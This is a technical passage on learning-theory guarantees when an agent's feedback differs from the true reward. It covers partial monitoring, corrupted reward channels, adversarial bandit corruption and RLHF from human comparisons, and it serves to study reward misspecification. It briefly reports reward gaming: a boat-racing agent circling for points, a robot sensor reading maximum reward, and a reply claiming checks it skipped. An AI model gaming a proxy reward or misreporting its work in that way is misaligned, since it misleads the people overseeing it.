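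Real demonstrators also differ from the standard models by more than a small error in a parameter. For example, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume exponential discounting, while many studies suggest that people discount the future hyperbolically. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. So improving the model can help in practice, even though a nearly correct model isn't guaranteed to yield a nearly correct reward.

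## Whether the feedback can support a guarantee on the true reward

The metrics above are computed from the true reward, but a learning agent has only its feedback. With some kinds of feedback, no algorithm can keep true regret low, however long it runs. Whether this happens depends on which other true rewards could have produced the same feedback.

### Two senses of misspecification

The word "misspecification" covers two problems. In reward misspecification, the reward that generates the agent's feedback differs from the true reward, as when the homework service trains on "helpful" clicks. In model misspecification, the feedback may be correct, but the learner's class of models cannot represent the reward or dynamics that generate it.

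To see the second problem on its own, suppose the service gives every pupil a similar problem afterwards and records whether the pupil solves it. The feedback now has the true means, which are 0.5 for a hint, 0.7 for explaining the method and 0.2 for the finished answer. But suppose the service assumes that success is a linear function of the reply's length, and the three replies have lengths 1, 2 and 3. No straight line fits all three means. With equal data on each reply, the least-squares line predicts about 0.62, 0.47 and 0.32, so the service chooses the hint and loses 0.2 per question compared with explaining the method, and further data on hints doesn't change its choice.

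More data of the same kind solves neither problem, but the remedies differ. A designer can detect model misspecification in the data, since explaining the method succeeds 70% of the time where the line predicts 47%, and can then use a more flexible model. Click data doesn't reveal the mismatch between clicks and learning, because a model with one mean per reply fits the clicks perfectly. A more flexible model would still predict only clicks. To correct the error, the service needs either a different signal or a justified assumption about how clicks relate to learning.

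### Two worlds with identical feedback

Suppose there are two actions and two possible worlds. In world 1, the first action has a true reward of 1 and the second has a true reward of 0. In world 2, the rewards are swapped. Each action's feedback has the same distribution in both worlds.

Let $n$ be the expected number of rounds, out of $T$, in which the learner picks the first action. The learner's choices depend only on its feedback and its own random numbers, so $n$ is the same in both worlds. The learner's true regret is therefore

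$$T - n \ \text{ in world 1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \ \text{ in world 2}.$$

The regrets in the two worlds add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. A learner that picks at random has regret exactly $T/2$ in both worlds, so the bound cannot be improved.

This proof applies to every algorithm, regardless of its computing power or memory. A prior can lower Bayesian regret but not this worst case.

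The homework service faces a less extreme version of this problem. In one world, the true means are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, as before. In another, the clicks are accurate, so the true means equal the click rates of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.8. The click rates are the same in both worlds. If the service gives the finished answer $n$ times in $T$ questions, its true regret $R_1$ in the first world is at least $0.5n$, and its true regret $R_2$ in the second is at least $0.2(T-n)$. Hence $2R_1 + 5R_2 \ge T$, and at least one of the two regrets is $T/7$ or more, which is about 142,900 over a million questions. UCB1 does very well in the second world, where proxy regret and true regret are equal, but has high true regret in the first.

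### Partial monitoring

Most feedback is informative but imperfect. Partial monitoring is a general framework for learning when the agent does not observe its own losses. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed a classification of all such problems with finitely many actions, outcomes and feedback symbols.

A partial monitoring game consists of two tables, both known to the learner. For each combination of action and outcome, one table gives the loss and the other gives a symbol. An adversary secretly fixes the sequence of outcomes in advance, and the learner sees only the symbols. Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single action, so it is regret on the true losses.

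Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a simple spam filter. The filter can output "don't know" for a loss of $c$, and it then receives the message's correct label.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam" | 0 | 1 | none |
| "Not spam" | 1 | 0 | none |
| "Don't know" | $c$ | $c$ | whether the message was spam |

Without the third action, this is the two-worlds problem, since the adversary can send either all spam or no spam. With the third action, the difficulty depends on $c$.

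To choose between two actions, a learner doesn't need to know the loss of each. It needs only the difference. Call two actions neighbours if a small change in the frequencies of the outcomes can switch the best action from one to the other. Neighbours $a$ and $b$ are globally observable if there is a function $v$ of the action taken and the symbol seen such that, for every outcome $i$,

$$\sum_{k} v(k, \Phi_{ki}) = L_{ai} - L_{bi},$$

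where $L$ is the loss table, $\Phi$ is the feedback table and the sum is over all actions $k$. The learner can then estimate the difference without bias by occasionally trying every action. The pair is locally observable if $v$ can be zero for all actions except $a$, $b$ and any others that are best whenever $a$ and $b$ tie for best. A game is globally or locally observable if all its pairs of neighbours are.

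For "spam" and "not spam", the difference in loss is −1 if the message is spam and +1 if it isn't. The equation holds if we set $v$ to −1 when "don't know" reveals that the message is spam, +1 when it reveals that it isn't, and 0 everywhere else. If we remove "don't know", the feedback is the same for both outcomes, so the left-hand side cannot equal −1 for one and +1 for the other.

The table shows the four possible rates at which the regret of the best learner grows in the worst case.

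| Type of game | Regret | Condition | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | one action is always best | $c = 0$ |
| Easy | $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors | locally observable | $0 < c \le 1/2$ |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | globally but not locally observable | $c > 1/2$ |
| Hopeless | $T$ | not globally observable | no "don't know" |

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the middle two rows by the extra loss a learner incurs to get information, which is small in easy games and large in hard ones. If $c$ is below 1/2, "don't know" is the best action when spam and other messages are about equally common, so the filter can get information with little extra loss just when the choice is difficult. If $c$ is above 1/2, guessing the more common kind is always better than "don't know", so the filter incurs extra loss whenever it gets information.

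The exponent 2/3 follows from a trade-off. Suppose $c = 1$ and messages are independent draws. The filter answers "don't know" to the first $m$ messages, then always guesses the kind it saw more often. The first phase adds at most $m$ to its regret. By Hoeffding's inequality, the second adds at most about $0.61\,T/\sqrt m$, whatever the share of spam. The sum of these bounds is smallest when $m$ is proportional to $T^{2/3}$. For a million messages, the best $m$ is about 4,510, which keeps regret to at most about 13,500.

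In this framework, the homework service's game is hopeless. An outcome specifies, for each reply, whether the pupil would click and whether the pupil would learn. The losses depend on learning and the feedback only on clicks, so no function of the feedback can equal a difference in losses. If the service can also test a pupil, which takes some of the pupil's time, the game becomes hard rather than hopeless, because the service can learn the true differences, but only by testing, which is never the best action.

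A positive result here assumes that the learner is given the loss table. The filter isn't told which messages are spam, but its table assigns a loss of exactly 1 to mistaking spam for ordinary mail. A designer can therefore use the classification only if they can specify how outcomes translate into true reward.

*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the four rates beyond finite tables, proving them up to logarithmic factors for finitely many actions whose losses and feedback depend linearly on an unknown parameter. In that setting, every hopeless game has at least two actions that could each be the best and that no feedback can distinguish. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives the corresponding lower bounds when the losses follow no statistical pattern.

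### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies the same question in MDPs. Each state $s$ has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent sees $C_s(R(s))$, where the corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. In another, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The paper measures regret against the true reward.

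Their first theorem considers an agent that cannot rule out any reward function or any corruption function. In that case, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which the true reward is $1 - R(s)$ and a different corruption function produces the same readings. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest true returns over $t$ steps in the first world. A policy that earns $G$ there earns $t - G$ in the mirror world, where the best possible return is $t - m$. Its two regrets add up to

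$$(M - G) + \big[(t - m) - (t - G)\big] = M - m,$$

so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. With two actions and true rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1), this gives $T/2$ again.

It might seem enough to assume that few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues show that it isn't, even in an environment that is easy in other ways. In their example, the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there, at most two of the $n$ risky states have false readings, and most states have fairly high true rewards. They analyse two agents. One maximises the readings. The other treats the readings only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. In the worst case, the long-run regret of both agents is $1 - 1/n$ per step, or 0.9 with ten risky states. (For the second agent, this holds for nearly every prior.)

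The second agent's failure is more surprising, because this agent isn't trying to obtain high readings. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that looks best given its beliefs. But the readings are also consistent with a world in which that state has the lowest true reward, $1/n$, and the state with the lowest reading has a true reward of 1. Only two readings are false in that world, so the limit on corruption doesn't exclude it, and the agent never receives evidence against its choice.

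The difficulty arises because the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state, so nothing contradicts a false reading. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. For example, while the robot is in the hall, a person could tell it what standing in the shower is worth. An agent that watches a supervisor act, or learns values from stories, also gets information about states other than its own.

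Suppose that an observation can be false only if the agent makes it from a corrupt state, and that at most $q$ states are corrupt. If the agent can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ different states, it can learn the true reward exactly. In the second case, at most $q$ of the observations are false, so the agent can find the true reward by majority vote. A standard algorithm then gives it sublinear true regret.

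The proof collects the observations with a random walk, which takes at most $4D|\mathcal A|^{2D}|\mathcal S|^3$ steps in expectation. $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $D$ is the expected time to travel between the two states farthest apart. With 10 states, 5 actions and $D = 3$, the bound is 187.5 million steps. A better search would need far fewer, so the theorem is useful mainly for its condition on who can observe what.

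That condition suits faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is. It suits human error less well, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and a majority vote cannot correct a bias that most people share.

### Rewards that only an experiment can reveal

In some problems the agent doesn't observe its reward but can take actions that reveal information about it. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. The robot can see each ball's metal but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it has to weigh some balls before it knows how well it is doing.

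Kosoy begins with a case in which no experiment helps. One action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the two states look identical, so the agent can't learn which is which. This is the two-worlds problem again, and Kosoy uses it to show that replacing the unseen reward with its expected value under the agent's beliefs doesn't solve the problem. If both worlds are equally likely, that expected value is always 1/2, so every policy is optimal and Bayesian regret is zero. But this regret no longer compares the agent with one that knows which world it is in. If the initial state is worth 1/2 and $\gamma = 0.9$, every policy has an expected return of 5 with or without the replacement, while an agent that knew the world would earn 9.5, so Bayesian regret on the actual reward is 4.5.

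To exclude such cases, Kosoy allows two states to have different rewards only if some policy would lead to different observations from them. The reward must also be continuous, and the reward of a random mixture of states must be the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such reward there is an experiment that estimates it without bias. The agent follows a policy that eventually stops, then computes a score from the record. The expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

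The regret bound applies to an agent that observes the state but doesn't know the transition probabilities, and so doesn't know what the states are worth. It limits Bayesian regret per step, which is the loss in discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. For $\gamma$ close to 1, this is at most about

$$c\,\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})(D_1 + 1)(D_2 + 1)(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest expected duration of an experiment. The dimensions $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how varied the possible reward functions are. The number $\tau$ measures how much the total reward can depend on the starting state. The guarantee requires $\tau$ to be finite, which rules out traps.

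The agent in the proof uses posterior sampling and runs an experiment before each draw of a new environment. If it experiments less often, it loses less time but acts on poorer estimates of the reward. Balancing these two losses produces the cube root. Over a horizon of about $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, the total loss grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as in hard partial monitoring games.

If $\tau$ and $t_{\text{est}}$ are both 10 and both dimensions are 1, the cube root is about 0.82 for $\gamma = 0.999$, a horizon of a thousand steps, and 0.10 for $\gamma = 0.999999$, a horizon of a million. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even if $c$ were 1, the bound would be nearly useless over the shorter horizon, though informative over the longer one. Kosoy doesn't give a value for $c$, and the theorem holds only in the limit.

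### Feedback with a limited total error

Another way to make learning possible is to limit the size of the error. Everitt and colleagues note that all their examples violate the seemingly natural assumption that the maximum error is small in every state. A limit on the total error is more plausible when most of the feedback is sound and the rest comes from, say, click fraud or fake reviews.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a bandit model of this kind. In each round, every action $a$ has a clean reward $r_t(a)$, drawn from a fixed distribution. An adversary can change it to $\tilde r_t(a)$ before the learner sees the reward of the action it picked. The total corruption is

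$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\big|\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)\big|.$$

The adversary knows the learner's probabilities but not which action the learner will draw in the current round, which favours learners that randomise. Algorithms such as UCB1 are vulnerable because they rely heavily on a few early observations. Changing a number of rounds proportional to $\ln T$ can make a related algorithm permanently discard the best action.

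Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of a learner at different speeds. If the system uses a slow copy in only 1% of rounds, that copy receives only about 1% of the corruption. When it discards an action, the faster copies must discard it too. The algorithm doesn't need $C$ as an input, but its regret bound multiplies $C$ by the number of actions, $N$, and divides it by the gaps.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaces this with an added term of order $NC$, again without knowing $C$. The algorithm works in epochs of increasing length and chooses its probabilities in each epoch using only data from the previous one. It never discards an action, so it keeps trying actions that looked bad because of corruption. As with UCBVI, the constants are large. For three actions with gaps of 0.2 and 0.5, a million rounds and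 a failure probability of 5%, the part of the bound without $C$ exceeds 2 billion with the proof's constants, while regret cannot exceed 500,000.

A term of order $C$ is unavoidable when regret is computed on the clean rewards. Gupta and colleagues prove this using two actions with rewards of 0 and 1. In each of the first $2C$ rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, so the expected corruption is $C$. The actions look identical during those rounds, so by the two-worlds argument the learner's regret is at least $C$ in one of the two possible worlds, even when $C$ is known in advance.

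If regret is instead computed on the corrupted rewards, EXP3 has regret of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$ at any level of corruption, because its theorem allows arbitrary rewards. Gupta and colleagues explain that this is consistent with their lower bound because, in their example, EXP3 loses heavily on the clean rounds and makes up for it on the corrupted ones. They argue that regret on the corrupted rewards is the wrong measure for click fraud, where nobody wants the learner to do well on fraudulent clicks.

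| | Rewards used to compute regret | How $C$ enters the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | corrupted | $NC$ multiplied by $1/\Delta_a$ and logarithms, added up over the inferior actions |
| EXP3 | corrupted | not at all |
| Zimmert and Seldin, as Ito reports | corrupted | $\sqrt{CN\ln T/\Delta}$ added |
| Gupta and colleagues | clean | $NC$ added |

Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound that is nearly linear in $C$ on corrupted rewards, for algorithms with logarithmic regret on clean data. This is consistent with the square root in the third row because their bound concerns losses that occur with some constant probability, while the square root concerns an average over runs, in which large gains can offset large losses.

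Ito's theorem for a learner that sees the reward of every action after each round has explicit constants. If the total corruption is $C$, regret on the corrupted rewards is at most

$$33 + \frac{100\ln N}{\Delta} + 10\sqrt{\frac{2C\ln N}{\Delta}}.$$

Suppose that the homework service could see how each of the three replies would have worked for every pupil, with $N = 3$ and $\Delta = 0.2$. For $C = 500$, the bound on corrupted rewards is about 1,320. Converting it to clean rewards adds $2C$, which gives 2,320. The factor of 2 appears because corruption can change both the learner's reward and the benchmark's. For $C = 50{,}000$, the bound is about 8,000 on corrupted rewards and 108,000 on clean ones. The choice of reward hardly matters when there is little corruption, but when there is a lot, the conversion term makes up nearly all of the guarantee on clean rewards.

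These results are informative only if the corruption eventually becomes rare. If each round is corrupt with a fixed probability $\eta$, the bound from Gupta and colleagues includes a term of order $\eta T$, which is the linear loss that a permanently biased proxy can cause. In the homework example, the clicks overstate the value of finished answers by 0.6 on every question. Over a million questions, $C$ is 600,000, and no bound of this kind is informative.

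The learner needs to know $C$ in some settings but not in others. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) considers a learner that infers an objective with $d$ components from an expert's choices. If the learner is given an upper limit $C$ on the corruption, its regret is of order $dR + C$, where $R$ sets the scale of the problem, and doesn't grow with $T$. If the corruption is at most of order $dR$, the learner can halve two of the algorithm's parameters and doesn't need to know $C$.

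### When the learner's models cannot fit the reward

The earlier bound for a linear bandit with $d$ features and a model error of up to $\epsilon$ was of order $d\sqrt T + \epsilon\sqrt d\,T$, so it has a term linear in $T$ even when the feedback is correct. With $d = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term is 10,000 and the second is about 31,600. The second term is larger once $T$ exceeds $d/\epsilon^2$, here 100,000 rounds.

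For the homework service that fits a straight line to reply length, $d$ is 2, since a line has a slope and an intercept. The best line comes within 0.175 of all three means, so the second, linear term is about 0.25 per question. The service actually loses 0.2 per question by giving hints, which is close to that figure, so the linear term reflects a real loss and not just a weakness of the proof.

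Larger problems need more flexible models, such as neural networks, and more care in defining the error. According to *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023), a small error in the learner's model of the value function can make the number of samples the learner needs grow exponentially, even for linear models. Bounds that avoid this growth assume that the model can closely approximate the transition probabilities, or the step that computes values from them. Many also require the error to be small for every state and action.

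Li and Yang weaken the last requirement. Their error $\zeta$ is an average over the states and actions that a policy actually visits, so the model may be badly wrong in places that the relevant policies rarely reach. For $K$ episodes of length $H$ and a class of models with complexity $d$, they prove regret of order

$$\mathrm{poly}(dH)\cdot\big(\sqrt K + K\zeta\big),$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\mathrm{poly}(dH)$ is a polynomial in $dH$. Since this factor multiplies both terms, we can compare them without knowing it. If $\zeta = 0.01$, they are equal at 10,000 episodes. After a million episodes, $\sqrt K$ is 1,000 and $K\zeta$ is 10,000, so about ten elevenths of the bound comes from misspecification.

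The algorithm finds the model that best fits the data and keeps all models within a certain distance of it. It then acts optimally for the most optimistic of these. In an ordinary optimistic algorithm, the distance accounts only for random error. Here it also has to allow for $\zeta$, because otherwise the algorithm could exclude the best available model. The basic version therefore needs to know $\zeta$ in advance. Li and Yang add a second algorithm, which runs on top of the first and achieves a bound of the same order without that knowledge. Not knowing $\zeta$ thus has little effect on the rate, but the designer still cannot calculate the guarantee without some estimate of it. (Learning from human comparisons often adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which requires a separate analysis of misspecification.)

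Both kinds of misspecification can occur in the same system. If the homework service fitted a straight line to clicks, its proxy regret would include a term linear in $T$ for the poor fit, and the conversion to true regret would add at most $2eT$ for the difference between clicks and learning. A more flexible model could remove only the first term.

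## Regret guarantees when the reward is learned from human comparisons

A person who can't score explanations consistently can often still tell which of two is better. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models, developers fit a reward function to such comparisons and then train a policy to score highly on it. The fitted function is a proxy for the true reward, so a bound on regret under the true reward needs assumptions about how people choose, which reward functions the learner can fit and which responses people compared.

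### How comparisons determine a reward

Most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ a latent reward $r(x,a)$ and assumes that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\mathbb{P}(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the homework service asks teachers to compare its replies, and the latent reward is 2 for explaining the method (A), 1 for a hint (B) and 0 for the finished answer (C). Teachers then prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to all three rewards changes neither these probabilities nor regret.

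The learner picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r}\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)}\ln\sigma\big(r(x,a_+)-r(x,a_-)\big),$$

where $a_+$ is the preferred response and $a_-$ the other one. If teachers prefer A in 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the fitted difference is $\ln(73/27) \approx 0.99$. Large differences are much harder to estimate. Fewer than 20 comparisons are roughly enough to tell a difference of 0 from a difference of 1, but telling 5 from 6 takes about a thousand, because people pick the better response 99.3% of the time in one case and 99.8% in the other.

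Theorems about comparisons measure regret with the latent reward. They bound true regret only if the latent reward is also what the designer wants.

### Dueling regret

In online learning, the learner decides which responses people compare. In round $t$ it runs two policies, $\pi_{1,t}$ and $\pi_{2,t}$, and observes which result the person prefers. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, define the dueling regret as

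$$\mathrm{Reg}_D(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J_r(\pi^*)-\frac{J_r(\pi_{1,t})+J_r(\pi_{2,t})}{2}\right],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the latent reward. This is the average of the two policies' ordinary regrets, so neither policy's regret can exceed twice the dueling regret. A round adds nothing only if both policies are optimal. Showing A next to C, for example, has a dueling regret of (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

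A standard algorithm that treats "the person preferred the first response" as a reward of 1 would learn to pair A with C, because the first response is preferred most often in that pair. Its regret on the comparison signal would be sublinear, but its dueling regret would grow by 1 per round. Kausik and colleagues prove that every algorithm with sublinear regret on the signal fails in this way.

Their own method keeps a set of models that are consistent with the data. It considers only policies that are optimal under at least one of these models, and among them it runs the pair whose difference in return is most uncertain. As learning proceeds, bad policies drop out, so both responses improve. If people give one comparison per pair of episodes, the method's dueling regret is of order

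$$\big(S\sqrt{HA}+\sqrt{d_E\,d_C}\big)\sqrt T,$$

up to logarithmic factors. As before, $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps. The eluder dimension $d_E$ measures how many trajectories can each still have an uncertain reward after the learner has fitted all earlier ones, and $d_C$ is the logarithm of the number of functions it takes to approximate the whole class of rewards. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, $d_E = d_C = 10$ and a million rounds, the expression is about 80,700, or 0.08 per round before constants and logarithms.

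The theorem requires the learner's classes to contain the true reward and transition probabilities. It also requires people's choices to depend only on the difference in latent reward, through a function that is neither too steep nor too flat, as in the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards.

### Offline data and coverage

RLHF often starts from a fixed set of comparisons between responses that a base policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ generated. This literature calls it the reference policy. The learner can't ask about new responses, so it matters how well the data cover the behaviour of the policy it is judging. For one prompt, the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

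$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right].$$

If the reference policy gives a response with probability $p$, a policy that always gives that response has a coefficient of $1/p$. The coefficient is 2 for $p = 0.5$ and 1,000 for $p = 0.001$, so a larger coefficient means poorer coverage.

The coefficient limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. Let $\Delta(a)=|\hat r(a)-r(a)|$ be the error and $\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta^2]$ its mean square on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

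$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Delta\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]\varepsilon^2}=\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}.$$

This bound can be exact. If the reward model overrates one response by 3, and the reference policy gives that response once in a thousand times, then $\varepsilon$ is only 0.095. A policy that always gives that response has an error of $\sqrt{1000\times 0.009}=3$.

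If $\hat\pi$ maximises the fitted reward, its regret against any policy $\pi^*$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}+\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\varepsilon^2}$. The first term accounts for the reward model underrating $\pi^*$, and the second for it overrating $\hat\pi$. A designer can hope that the data cover good behaviour, which keeps $C^{\pi^*}$ small, but $C^{\hat\pi}$ can still be large unless the algorithm limits it.

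### KL and chi-squared penalties

RLHF usually discourages large changes by subtracting a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right].$$

The chi-squared divergence is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}-1\Big)^2\right]=\tfrac12\big(C^\pi-1\big).$$

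For a policy that always gives a response with reference probability 0.001, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 499.5. The chi-squared penalty grows in step with the coverage coefficient, so it limits the very quantity that magnifies errors. (The same argument works for occupancy measures in an MDP.)

The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple form. Let $\lambda>0$ be the weight on the penalty and define

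$$\pi_\lambda(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(a)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi_\lambda(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+\lambda\ln Z$. Substituting this into the penalised objective gives, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\lambda\ln Z-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

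The last divergence is never negative and is zero only for $\pi=\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique maximiser.

With a chi-squared penalty, the maximiser is instead $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\cdot\max\{(r(a)-b)/\lambda,\,0\}$, where the cutoff $b$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Above the cutoff, a response's probability rises linearly with its reward, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty.

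Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a small example to show why this matters when coverage is poor. The learner sees $n$ comparisons between responses drawn from a reference policy. Half of the time, the policy gives a safe response worth 0.5. It gives each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, and a worthless response the rest of the time. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner can find out which is which only from the data. With $n=1{,}000$, there is a 13.5% chance that no comparison includes either rare response. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and the learner may mistake the bad response for the good one.

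At $\lambda=0.05$, the KL-penalised policy gives the bad response 96% of the time, while the chi-squared version gives it 0.6% of the time and the safe response 99.4%. A stronger KL penalty would help in this example. At $\lambda=0.14$, the KL-penalised policy gives the safe response 94% of the time and loses only about 0.03 compared with always giving it. Huang and colleagues' claim that no KL weight gives a comparable guarantee depends on a more elaborate construction in their appendix.

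Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation, adapts a popular method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO puts the formula $r(a)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+\text{constant}$ into the likelihood, so that it can train the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The new algorithm uses

$$r(a)=\lambda\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right]+\text{constant},$$

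which corresponds to penalising both divergences at once. The chi-squared part limits overoptimisation. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, which the formula needs.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ and a suitable $\lambda$, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\lesssim$ omits a constant, $R_{\max}$ is the largest latent reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the learner's class, and $V$ bounds the differences between the rewards these policies imply. The comparator $\pi^*$ can be any policy, and only its coverage appears in the bound. According to Huang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that the guarantees for standard methods depend instead on the coverage of the worst-covered policy, at least for a simple class of policies.

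The best $\lambda$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which the designer may not know. A default $\lambda$ gives a bound with $C^{\pi^*}$ in place of its square root. The exponential factor arises because large reward differences are hard to estimate. With $R_{\max}=1$, $V=2$, $C^{\pi^*}=10$, a million policies and $\delta=0.05$, bringing the expression down to 0.1 takes about 3.7 million comparisons. Raising $R_{\max}$ to 3 and $V$ to 6 multiplies that number by about 27,000.

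| | Online bound (Kausik and colleagues) | Offline bound (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | the learner chooses what people compare | $n$ comparisons of the reference policy's responses |
| How people choose | by the difference in latent reward | Bradley–Terry |
| Learner's class | contains the reward and the transitions | contains the best policy under the combined penalty |
| Coverage | no condition | of the comparator only |
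| Rate | total dueling regret of order $\sqrt T$ | regret per response of order $1/\sqrt n$ |

### When people's choices do not follow the model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all annotators share one reward function. Suppose that 60% of pupils are in a hurry and assign the finished answer a reward 3 higher than the method, while 40% have an exam coming and assign the method a reward 6 higher than the answer. On average, the method's reward is 0.6 higher. But comparisons don't record how strongly a pupil prefers a reply, so the finished answer wins 57% of them, and its fitted reward is 0.29 higher than the method's. More comparisons would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the ranking.

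Some preferences do not fit any reward function. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward. Some methods search for an equilibrium between policies instead, but Huang and colleagues prove that for such general preferences, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data covers the comparator policy.

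In the example of the hurried pupils, the difference between people is fixed. Kausik and colleagues study internal states that change during an interaction. For instance, a confusing first paragraph can frustrate a reader, which affects how they judge the rest. In their model, the reward depends on this hidden state as well as the text. A policy that reacts only to the current visible state can have linear regret, because it ignores the history that shaped the person's reaction.

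One remedy is to treat the whole history as the state, but with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps there are about $10^{17}$ histories. The bound above avoids this because the visible states still follow ordinary MDP transitions and only the reward depends on the history. The bound requires that the hidden state be a fixed function of the visible history and that the learner's class contain that function. If a pupil has an exam next week and nothing in the conversation reveals it, neither condition holds.

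Feedback during the interaction can help a great deal. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock with $H$ digits and $A$ options per digit. If the only feedback comes after the last digit, every algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{A^HT}$ over $T$ attempts. For six digits with ten options each and a million attempts, this is a million, so the bound allows a loss on nearly every attempt. If the lock may click after each correct digit, the measure of difficulty in their bound falls from about a million to 10.

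Annotators may also see too little of the situation. Suppose the homework service can either check its arithmetic or just claim that it did, and teachers see only the final text. If the two replies look the same, teachers choose each half of the time, regardless of which is correct. This is the problem of two worlds with identical feedback, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. If the unchecked reply reads more smoothly, teachers prefer it, and Bradley–Terry may fit their choices perfectly. A history-dependent reward model doesn't help, because the missing information never influenced the choices.

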